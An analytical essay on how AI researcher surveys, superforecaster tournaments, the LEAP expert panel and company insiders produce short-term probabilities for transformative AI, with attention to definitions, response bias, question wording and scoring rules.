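# Surveys and Track Records of AI Forecasters as a Basis for Short-Term Probabilities of Transformative AI

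## What is being forecast, and who forecasts it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody can measure how close it is, so most published estimates of its arrival rest on judgement. AI researchers answer surveys, people with good forecasting records compete in tournaments, and employees and leaders of AI companies say what they expect. Probabilities for the next few years usually come from one of these sources. The forecasts are almost never about transformative AI itself, so how far to trust a probability taken from them depends first on what was being forecast.

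### Transformative AI and its stand-ins

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2016 post for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky conceded that this left a great deal to judgement and added a more detailed version that any one of three developments would satisfy. AI could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages, as these stood in 2016. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition directly.

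Most people who encountered the definition underestimated the scale of change it describes. They took it for something like the "4th industrial revolution" of business talk, so Open Philanthropy later published a clarification. It charts six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution is much larger than the changes that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

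A threshold like this is hard to put on a questionnaire. According to the same clarification, the outcome of the industrial revolution may have been settled by 1810, when most of its effects were still to come. A respondent asked for "the year of transformative AI" could reasonably give the year of the decisive invention or the year the statistics moved, which might be decades apart. Specialists also disagree on how much change is enough. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes three levels and reserves the highest, "radically transformative AI", for change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, set the threshold at replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work.

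One survey asked attendees of three AI conferences when AI systems could do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do, without using the term "transformative AI". The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do half of these tasks within 10 years, 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50 years. Raising the share from 90% to 99% doubled the forecast time, so a small change in what counts as "all" human work can move a forecast by decades.

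Most forecasts concern one of three milestones. AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers about two of them in surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the 2023 definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task better than human workers and at a lower cost. Full automation of labour arrives when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both milestones, the researchers were asked to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

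The third milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people define in many ways. The definition used here comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and forecasters who answer regular surveys, and appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| | HLMI | Full automation of labour | AGI, as LEAP defined it in 2026 |
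|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the wording | Grace and colleagues | Grace and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Work covered | Every task | Every occupation | Every mainly non-physical occupation, and at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each |
| Human yardstick | Human workers | Human workers | A professional at the 90th percentile, at 2025 performance |
| Cost | Lower than a human's | Lower than a human's | Up to five times a human's |
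| What must exist | The ability to do it | The ability to build the machines | A commercially available system |
| Who decides | Nobody named | Nobody named | More than half of the LEAP panel |

Read literally, HLMI is the most demanding of these. It is not met if machines do even one task worse than people or at a higher cost. Grace and colleagues point out that, because occupations are made up of tasks, a world with HLMI would already have full automation of labour or be very close to it. LEAP's definition is much looser in scope. It excludes jobs such as plumbing, allows machines to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each office job, and allows them to cost more than people. It is stricter about quality and availability, since the machine has to beat a very good professional and be on sale.

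Respondents have not followed this logic. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI and in 2116 for full automation of labour. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first survey in the series, also found a gap, though it described the two questions as logically similar. "The researchers' median" can therefore refer to either of two dates 69 years apart. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom also used the label HLMI, but for machines that can carry out most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much less demanding standard.

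A date for any of these milestones is not a date for transformative AI. Transformative AI could come earlier, because Open Philanthropy meant its term to be less restrictive than HLMI or AGI, and AI that surpassed people in a few fields, such as scientific research, might be enough. It could also come much later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. Computer scientists mostly forecast the capability and economists mostly forecast the effects, so "AGI by 2030" and "no major labor impact until 2045" can both be right. When American factories electrified, productivity gains trailed the first adoption by two to four decades. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT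 had 100 million users within two months), so the old lags may be a poor guide.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate AI's capabilities from its economic effects. They asked respondents to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses humans in most cognitive and physical tasks. Under that assumption, experts forecast US economic growth of only around 4% a year, compared with 2.5% without that assumption. Someone who holds this view can expect HLMI soon and still think transformative AI, as measured by growth, is unlikely.

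The choice of milestone can affect a forecast more than anything else. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports on a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" by 2060, meaning a system able to pass four set tests, including a two-hour Turing test and an old Atari game. In a survey just after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance to AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. They gave a 3.8% chance to "transformative AI" by 2070, which the survey defined by economic growth, as a year in which world output is more than 15% higher than in any previous year.

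### A timeline is a curve

A full forecast, which the field calls a timeline, gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each date, though people often report only a single year. If T is the arrival date, the timeline is the function F(t) = P(T ≤ t). The curve starts near zero, never falls, and crosses 50% at the median year. It may never reach 100%, because some forecasters think the milestone may never come. For example, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and named 2050 as the median year if it does come, which implies a probability of roughly 40% by 2050 (80% × 50%).

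The median says little about the early part of the curve. Take two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, who both say at the end of 2026 that their median is 2046. Ana thinks the decisive step could come at any time and gives it the same chance, 3.4%, in every year that it has not yet happened. Ben thinks that something essential is missing and will take years to find. He gives a third of one percent to each of the next four years and 4.2% to each year after that. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is

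- for Ana, 1 − 0.966⁴, or about 13%;
- for Ben, 1 − 0.9967⁴, or about 1.3%.

Both curves pass 50% in 2046, and by 2036 they are already close, at 29% and 24%. They would look identical in a survey that published only medians, even though the probability of transformation before 2031 is ten times as high on one curve as on the other.

The 2023 survey of researchers looks more like Ana's forecast. Its combined forecast for HLMI was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and a constant yearly chance with the same median would give almost the same probability by 2027. Someone who saw only the 2047 median would not know that the same researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within about four years of the survey.

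The way such a curve is built affects its early years. Grace and colleagues collected three points from each respondent. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the other half gave the years in which they would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, through each person's points and averaged the curves. For anyone who answered about dates at least 10 years away, the probability for the next five years comes from the fitted curve rather than from an answer they gave. A gamma curve also eventually rises to 100%, so it can't represent a chance that the event never happens.

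"Short-term" here means roughly the next five years, from the end of 2026 to the end of 2031. The quantity of interest is the probability that transformative AI will have arrived by the end of that period.

### The forecasters

AI researchers are the largest group of forecasters. To be invited to the AI Impacts survey, a person needs only to have published peer-reviewed work at a leading AI venue in the previous year, and 2,778 people responded in 2023. Grace and colleagues think that familiarity with the technology puts these researchers in a good position to make educated guesses, but note that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it.

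Superforecasters, by contrast, have a record of accuracy but need not know anything about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The others qualified by doing very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Their advantage persisted over several years, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the questions were mainly geopolitical and short-range, and Hadshar found limited evidence that the skill extends to technical subjects, distant dates or events without precedent.

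Surveys also include experts in other fields for their knowledge of the world around the technology. LEAP recruits well-cited economists and policy institute staff whom policymakers would be likely to consult. An economist who has studied how inventions spread may be better than an AI researcher at judging how a working system would come to change the economy, even if the economist can't train a model. In the 2022 tournament, "experts" included specialists in nuclear and biological risk, so a figure for "experts" needs checking before anyone treats it as the view of people who work on AI.

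Company insiders are employees or leaders of companies that train frontier models, meaning the most capable ones of the day. The case for consulting them is that they can see unreleased systems and know what their employer plans to build next. They also have money and reputation at stake. LEAP identifies its industry members by their contributions to frontier models or their jobs at heavily funded AI companies, so the group is not limited to frontier companies. The best-known insider forecasts, however, are public statements by chief executives, who were not sampled and who chose their own wording and timing. Insiders also overlap with researchers, because many company scientists publish at the same conferences. LEAP sorts its members by current employer.

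Members of the public need no qualification. Their answers serve as a comparison, and LEAP weights them to match the US population.

People consult these groups because they have nothing better. Trends in computing power and test scores can be measured, but using them to predict when AI will transform society takes judgement, and Grace and colleagues concede that there are no established methods for doing this well. Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for a range of scenarios, as defence planners do for unlikely wars, rather than argue over precise probabilities. This is sensible, but preparation takes money and time, and a 1% chance within five years does not justify as much of either as a 30% chance.

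Open Philanthropy faced this problem in 2016, when it was deciding whether to make AI risk a priority. Karnofsky looked at the expert surveys and judged that the answers were mostly off the cuff. The foundation gave more weight to long conversations with three technical advisers and settled on a probability of at least 10% for transformative AI within 20 years. The advisers were friends of Karnofsky's, and the foundation acknowledged in its post that they were not a representative sample. One of them was Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic.

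The same choice is harder now because the groups' forecasts have moved so far apart. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that some leaders of frontier companies expected AGI within one to four years, while forecasts on the platform Metaculus pointed to about 2033, under a definition of AGI that is fairly easy to meet. The researchers' date of 2047 and the LEAP experts' date of 2050 are much later than both. Turning these dates into a probability for the next five years requires knowing how accurate such forecasts have been, and whose should count for more when they conflict.

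## Who answers surveys of AI researchers, and how wording changes the result

The median of 2047 for HLMI combines the answers of 1,714 researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues. How far to trust it depends partly on who those researchers were and partly on whether different wording would have changed their answers.

Computer scientists have polled one another about human-level machines since the early 1970s, when Donald Michie ran one of the first such surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted 19 of these surveys. Their combined forecasts all put human-level AI after 2030, mostly between 2035 and 2050, though the usual range from 2016 onwards was 2040 to 2070. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a brief questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*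 (2025) gives the median expert's date from that period as around 2040 to 2050. In 2018, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed conference attendees about shares of paid work.

These polls used different definitions and different populations, so changes between them are hard to interpret. The AI Impacts series is more useful because Grace and colleagues have repeated almost the same questions since 2016.

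### From the invitation to the median year

In 2016, Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published the year before at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2022 they wrote to a random half of the latest authors at the same two conferences. In 2023 they added four more venues and tried to reach every author. They report collecting about 21,800 names and finding email addresses for 20,066, of which 18,459 worked. They offered one pilot group $50 and another nothing. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone and sent several reminders.

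AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked respondents for their "current best guesses" and gave an estimated completion time of about 15 minutes. The questions ranged from laundry-folding robots to human extinction, so respondents are unlikely to have spent long on the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

Respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Half of the sample gave probabilities for fixed dates, which for this question were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead instead of the usual 10, 20 and 50. The 40 was a slip in an early survey, and the researchers kept it so that the waves would stay comparable. A smaller group, 774 people in 2023, answered a question about full automation of labour instead.

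| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | Authors at two conferences | Random half of authors at the same two | Authors at six venues |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| HLMI, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, 50% chance by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and averaging the individual curves involves several judgement calls. These choices matter little for the HLMI median. When Zhang and colleagues combined the 2016 answers by another method, they got 2058 instead of 2061.

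AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and 1,580 researchers answered. The announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI in its full title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but gives no median years. The 2047 figure therefore reflects opinions from October 2023, and the field has changed a lot since then.

Opinions can also change quickly. The HLMI median hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then came forward 13 years in about fourteen months. The new venues do not explain this, because the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held much the same views as the rest. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and researchers probably learned something from them. But Grace and colleagues also asked in both 2022 and 2023 about 32 narrower tasks, such as assembling Lego from instructions, and those dates came forward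 by only one year on average. The date for full automation came forward by 48 years, after moving 28 years later between 2016 and 2022. It is hard to think of evidence that would justify both changes. More probably, people do not have firm views about the distant dates.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether individuals stick to their answers. In 2019 they recontacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey, received 84 replies and could match 49 of them with the earlier answers. As a group, these 49 moved their 50% date for HLMI from 2062 to 2076, a shift of fourteen years in a little over three. The change was not statistically significant, but in so small a group only a very large one would have been. Over the same period the field's median went from 2058 to 2060. The field's median can therefore stay steady even when individual researchers change their answers considerably.

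It also hides how much they disagree. In 2023, individual forecasts for HLMI ranged from the next few years to after 2100. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how much their views on HLMI timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% said "a lot".

### The people who did not answer

About 85% of the researchers contacted in 2023 did not take the survey. With so many missing, the responses alone can't rule out any median for the whole population, so defending the survey's median as representative requires evidence about who didn't respond.

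A self-selected audience can be very unrepresentative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, on the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. The AI researchers had given a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Slightly different wording and more than two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but people who attend an event about a danger are presumably more worried about it than most.

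Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by taking names from publication lists, so that the survey did not spread from friend to friend, and by keeping the invitation vague; the 2023 email described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Critics were not satisfied, and Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to them in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025.

The survey assigned questions to respondents at random, so only a fraction of them answered any given question. Some critics mistakenly concluded that the rest had skipped it or left in disapproval. Of those who answered anything in 2023, 95% reached the end, and no more than 10% of the people who saw any ordinary question failed to answer it. Grace calculated that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction questions had been the least worried people in the sample, the median would still be 5%. About 15% of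 those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They saw at most three pages, and extinction first came up on the third.

The more serious charge is that worried researchers were more eager to take part. Grace concedes that people who work on AI safety probably responded more often. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so that group was probably no more than about a tenth of the sample. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. This is good evidence against the charge, because people who have hardly considered the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey to make a point about it.

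The 2023 survey had a 15% response rate. Grace cites an analysis in which the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A larger survey of AI researchers, published in 2025 and with similar recruitment, had a 4% response rate.

Open Philanthropy, which had made AI risk a priority, paid for part of the work, and some critics suspect that the survey is biased toward the funder's views. Grace replies that such surveys are easy to fund, and that much of the money goes to respondents in order to reduce bias. This is an argument about motive, which outsiders can't check. A better safeguard is that the team registered its analysis plan before the 2023 survey and published the questions and anonymised data, so sceptics can check them for bias.

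Most of this exchange concerns extinction, and only part of it applies to dates. The best evidence on dates comes from comparing the backgrounds of respondents and non-respondents. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Those who did respond expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than everyone else, so a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. The regional gap was much wider in 2016, when *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported a median of 30 years until HLMI for respondents educated in Asia and 74 years for those educated in North America. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted a person's answer.

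Industry researchers are a minority in these samples. In the 2016 survey, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, with some in both. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, academics were more likely to reply than people in industry. The "researchers' view" is thus largely an academic view, which matters when comparing it with what company insiders say.

Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The sample has few enthusiasts with an agenda, but most of its predicted dates come from people who had given the question little thought before they were invited to take the survey.

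Still, different groups of specialists give fairly similar answers to the same question. In 2017 Toby Walsh asked other experts an HLMI question almost identical to the one in the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compares the medians, which were 2065 for roboticists, 2061 for AI experts and 2057 for the machine-learning researchers. This eight-year range is small compared with the difference that a change of wording can make.

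### Tasks or occupations

The largest wording effect is between HLMI and full automation of labour. The two medians were 75 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. Respondents were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so the gap cannot come from asking different kinds of people. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes it, but they suggest several possible causes, and their data make some more likely than others.

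Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. A respondent who expected a world war or a ban on AI research could therefore consistently give a later date for full automation. For the assumption to explain the whole gap, though, respondents would have to put the chance of a disruption that stops AI within 14 years at around 70%, and hardly anyone in the field talks as if they believe that. The 70% comes from comparing the two forecasts for 2037. A constant yearly chance that matches the published HLMI forecast gives about 33% by that year, while the forecast for full automation had reached only 10%.

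Some respondents may have read full automation as the actual replacement of workers, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. The researchers saw such misreadings when they tested the questions. Such misreadings may well explain part of the gap. A delay as long as the one in factory electrification would account for between a third and a little over half of the 69 years.

Testing also suggested that the word "occupations", unlike "tasks", made people think of physical work. But respondents do not seem to have found physical work the hardest for AI. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, sooner than they expected HLMI. The two tasks they placed furthest away were proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal (22 years) and solving a famous open problem in mathematics (27 years).

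The remaining explanation is the questions that came just before. Respondents in the full-automation group were first asked when machines could replace truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers. They were then asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in the sciences. So when they reached the question about all occupations, they already had a hard-to-automate job in mind, often their own. In 2016 the regional medians for replacing AI researchers were 80 to 124 years, compared with 10 to 13 years for truck drivers. Someone who had just estimated a century for their own job would be inconsistent if they then said all work would be automatable in 40 years.

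This is probably the largest part of the explanation, and it makes the HLMI figure less credible. HLMI covers every task, including AI researchers' own work. If a few reminders of difficult jobs are enough to push the date back by decades, the people who got no reminders probably were not thinking of those jobs. Their answers even conflict with the task forecasts from the same survey. The median forecast put HLMI 24 years away, three years sooner than solving a famous mathematical problem, which a machine able to do every task should be able to do. On the other hand, the reminders may have pushed people's estimates too late. In 2016, respondents educated in Asia put full automation of labour 104 years away and the automation of AI research 109 years away, although the first includes the second.

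Respondents do not seem to read definitions closely unless prompted. Zhang and colleagues gave the people they newly contacted in 2019 an easier milestone than the 2016 group had. Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, whereas the 2016 definition required them to do every task at a lower cost. The easier milestone should have produced an earlier date, but the forecast was 2060, compared with 2058 for the 2016 definition. Yet the conference attendees, who were asked about both 90% and 99% of paid tasks in the same questionnaire, clearly distinguished between the two thresholds. Respondents who see only one definition may be answering a vaguer question about when AI will be as good as people.

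### Years or probabilities

A survey can ask for the year in which the chance of an event reaches 50%, or for the chance that it happens by a fixed year. Both questions find points on the same curve, but respondents answer them inconsistently. In 2023, respondents who named years gave a median of 2040 for HLMI (17 years away), while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it at 2057 (34 years away). The published figure of 2047 comes from averaging the two halves of the sample.

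The difference has the same direction in every wave and in the 2019 survey, where Zhang and colleagues found that people who named years gave timelines 57% shorter. The survey papers don't establish why. One likely reason is that asking for years assumes the milestone will eventually become 50% and then 90% likely. A doubter given fixed years can write 5%, 10% and 20%, but one asked to name years must either supply a date or write something like "never", which a few people did (the researchers entered it as 100 million years). The fixed years may also influence the answers, since a respondent who sees 10, 20 and 40 could take 40 years to be a normal time to wait.

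Nobody knows which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally. Some respondents had trouble with probabilities. In 2023, 196 people gave an event a lower chance of having happened by a later date than by an earlier one. This is impossible, so the researchers discarded those answers.

They tried a third approach, which asked about past progress. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, and the researchers extended that pace in a straight line. At that pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This is close to the HLMI answer of 24 years and far from the 93 years for full automation, so it lends the HLMI answer some support. But HLMI requires even the slowest area to reach human level, which would take longer than the median. Most respondents also thought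 progress had been speeding up, which a straight-line projection doesn't account for.

All this matters more for the next few years than the distance of the medians suggests. Suppose again that the yearly chance is constant, which reproduces the published 10% dates for both milestones quite well. Within five years of the 2023 survey, the chance of arrival would then be

- 18% for HLMI, from the people who named years;
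- 10% for HLMI, from the people who gave probabilities;
- 4% for full automation of labour.

These three numbers come from the same survey in the same month, and the highest is almost five times the lowest. Sampling error is small by comparison, so a larger sample would not remove the difference.

### Percentages or "1 in X"

Estimates of a few percent or less can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups of college graduates for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. One group answered in the ordinary way. The other first read the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that the second group's estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million, which would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

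The experiment introduced the "1 in X" format and the examples together, so it does not show which of them changed the answers. The examples alone could have done so, because a person who has just read that lightning is a 1-in-300,000 risk has a reference point for unlikely events and will probably answer with a risk of about that size or smaller.

Grace doubts that the finding undermines the researchers' 5%. The main argument in the AI Impacts FAQ is that someone who believes the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if only the answers near 5% stood for much smaller numbers. People who had thought more about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures, whereas confusion about small numbers should fade with thought. Grace adds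 that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once, and nobody has shown that the "1 in X" answers are more reliable.

This deals well with rounding, but less well with people who write 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" and have no particular number in mind. Another result suggests that some respondents do this. In the 2022 survey, one group gave the chance that AI causes extinction or disempowerment in any way, and another gave the chance that it does so because humans fail to control it. The second outcome is included in the first, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median was 10% and the first's was 5%. Grace (2022) suggested that different people had answered the two questions and that the median happened to lie near the border between answering 5% and answering 10%. But the 2023 survey, with far more respondents, had the same two medians, and the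 means differed in the same direction. Naming a cause apparently makes the outcome easier to imagine, and so makes it seem more probable.

The question format matters most for sceptics' forecasts of transformative AI. A person who enters 1% for the next five years could mean one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, and has little reason to work out which when answering in percentages. An average over many people hardly changes either way, because the high answers dominate it. If the sceptics are right, though, most of the useful information is in the difference between their 1% and a much smaller number, which the surveys did not measure.

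## Panels, tournaments, platforms and forecasting software

Researchers who answer an AI Impacts survey spend a few minutes on each date and lose nothing if they are wrong. Tournaments, standing panels, forecasting platforms and prediction markets give people more reason to be careful, usually by rewarding accuracy. Rewarding accuracy is straightforward when the outcome is known within a few months. For transformative AI, organisers have to give rewards long before anyone knows who was right, and how they do this affects what the forecasts mean.

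### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran for four months and ended on 31 October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI or other possible threats to humanity. They gave probabilities for catastrophes and technical milestones by dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2100, in four stages:

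1. Everyone forecast alone and wrote down their reasons.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and team members discussed their forecasts and revised them.
3. The organisers mixed the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team read another team's written arguments, and its members made their final changes.

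Rewarding only relative accuracy gives forecasters a reason to keep good arguments private, so the institute also rewarded rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The superforecasters and experts still hardly changed each other's minds about the danger from AI. Either the arguments were weak or the disagreement was about things that four months of discussion could not settle, such as how much to trust long chains of reasoning about unprecedented events.

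The forecasts have not changed since the tournament closed, a month before ChatGPT's release. The superforecasters' median of 2060 for "advanced AI" therefore shows what careful people thought in 2022, and it would be misleading to quote it as a current view.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's later project, LEAP, avoids this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. It began in June 2025 and is due to run for three years, with new questions roughly every month. The panel started with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Only 20 of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

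Most questions will eventually have a published answer. In the eighth wave, for example, panellists forecast the longest software task that an AI system would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, as measured by the evaluation group METR. Panellists also explain their answers, and wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half, so knowing which expert to believe would still leave a lot of uncertainty.

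LEAP's dates for AGI come from that eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The wave produced the 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and the median year of 2050. If AGI comes before 2100, the median expert sees a 25% chance of it by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
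|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |

The overall figures are approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The earliest published point is 2039, so how much of the 20% falls before the end of 2031 is unknown.

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the milestone in two ways. The main definition requires AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile, while a footnote to the same results sets a higher standard, AI that outperforms "the top human performance" on most non-physical work. Survey respondents pay little attention to such details, so the difference may not have changed many answers.

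The AGI question was new in that wave, so it can't show whether the panel's forecast dates have moved. The evidence of a shift comes from a different question, which panellists answered in mid-2025 and again nine months later. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 includes agriculture, and level 10 is for changes on the scale of the rise of humans.

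Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose modestly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Among the rest, about four moved up for every three who moved down.

The scale is useful because its upper levels come close to the definition of transformative AI. In the first wave, the institute gave the industrial revolution as an example of level 9. By spring 2026, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would be at level 9 or 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave about 32%. Both are much higher than the 20% that the AGI answers imply for 2039. Part of the gap exists because the 35% is an average, which a minority of very confident people can pull up, while the 20% comes from medians. Some panellists probably also think that AI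 could transform society without being able to do nearly all office work.

The Forecasting Research Institute used two further waves, which produced no new AGI dates, to find out what people would expect if AI progressed slowly or rapidly up to 2030. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% after slow progress and 1% after rapid progress. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, even after rapid progress, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by only 5% a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Karger and colleagues found the same reluctance to forecast fast growth.

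### Questions that only other forecasters can settle

In the XPT, the institute could wait for the answers to questions about 2024 but not for those about 2100, so on distant questions it rewarded participants for predicting other participants' forecasts.

The idea is less circular than it sounds, because a participant guessing the median forecast of a separate group with the same evidence, trying equally hard, does not know what mistakes that group will make. The best guess is therefore whatever the evidence seems to support. Participants who give careless or exaggerated answers lose money, and the organisers can pay the winners within weeks.

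However, the method has a serious weakness for AI timelines. Someone who has seen an impressive unreleased system should expect the other group, which has not seen it, to name a later date, so the reward encourages this person to give that date too. If everyone in the group makes the same mistake, those who predict it win. Paying people this way makes them take more care, but it can't show whether the group is right.

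LEAP deals with AGI differently: the panel will judge later whether the milestone has been reached. By then the panellists will have seen the technology, and a majority vote avoids long arguments over the exact wording of a definition. However, forecasters are still predicting the panel's verdict rather than AGI's arrival, so someone who is sure that AGI will arrive in 2040 but expects the experts to deny it for a decade should answer 2050.

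### How a share of votes became a probability

In its first report, from November 2025, LEAP confused a verdict with an event on the panel's most direct question about the next few years.

Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer. The panellists then predicted what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

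The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Two contributors to an online forum objected. The first pointed out that the institute had left out the words "best match", which matter because a world that falls short of the rapid scenario may still resemble it more than the other two. The second worked out in detail the more important objection, that a share of votes is not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

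The size of the error depends on how the panel would vote in each case. Let p be a panellist's probability of rapid progress. Suppose that this panellist expects 90% of the panel to recognise rapid progress if it happens, and 20% to choose "rapid" even if it does not. The share they should expect is

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p).

With p at 23%, this comes to 36%. A panellist who answered 23% would think rapid progress has only a 4% chance. The share equals the probability only if the panellist expects the whole panel to agree and to be right. The institute scores these answers by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share. Under absolute error, the best answer in this example would be 20% for anyone who thought rapid progress less likely than not.

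Few people do this sort of calculation during a survey. The question was three and a half pages long, and one superforecaster on the panel later admitted that they had simply given a probability. The 23% therefore mixes answers to at least two questions, in unknown proportions.

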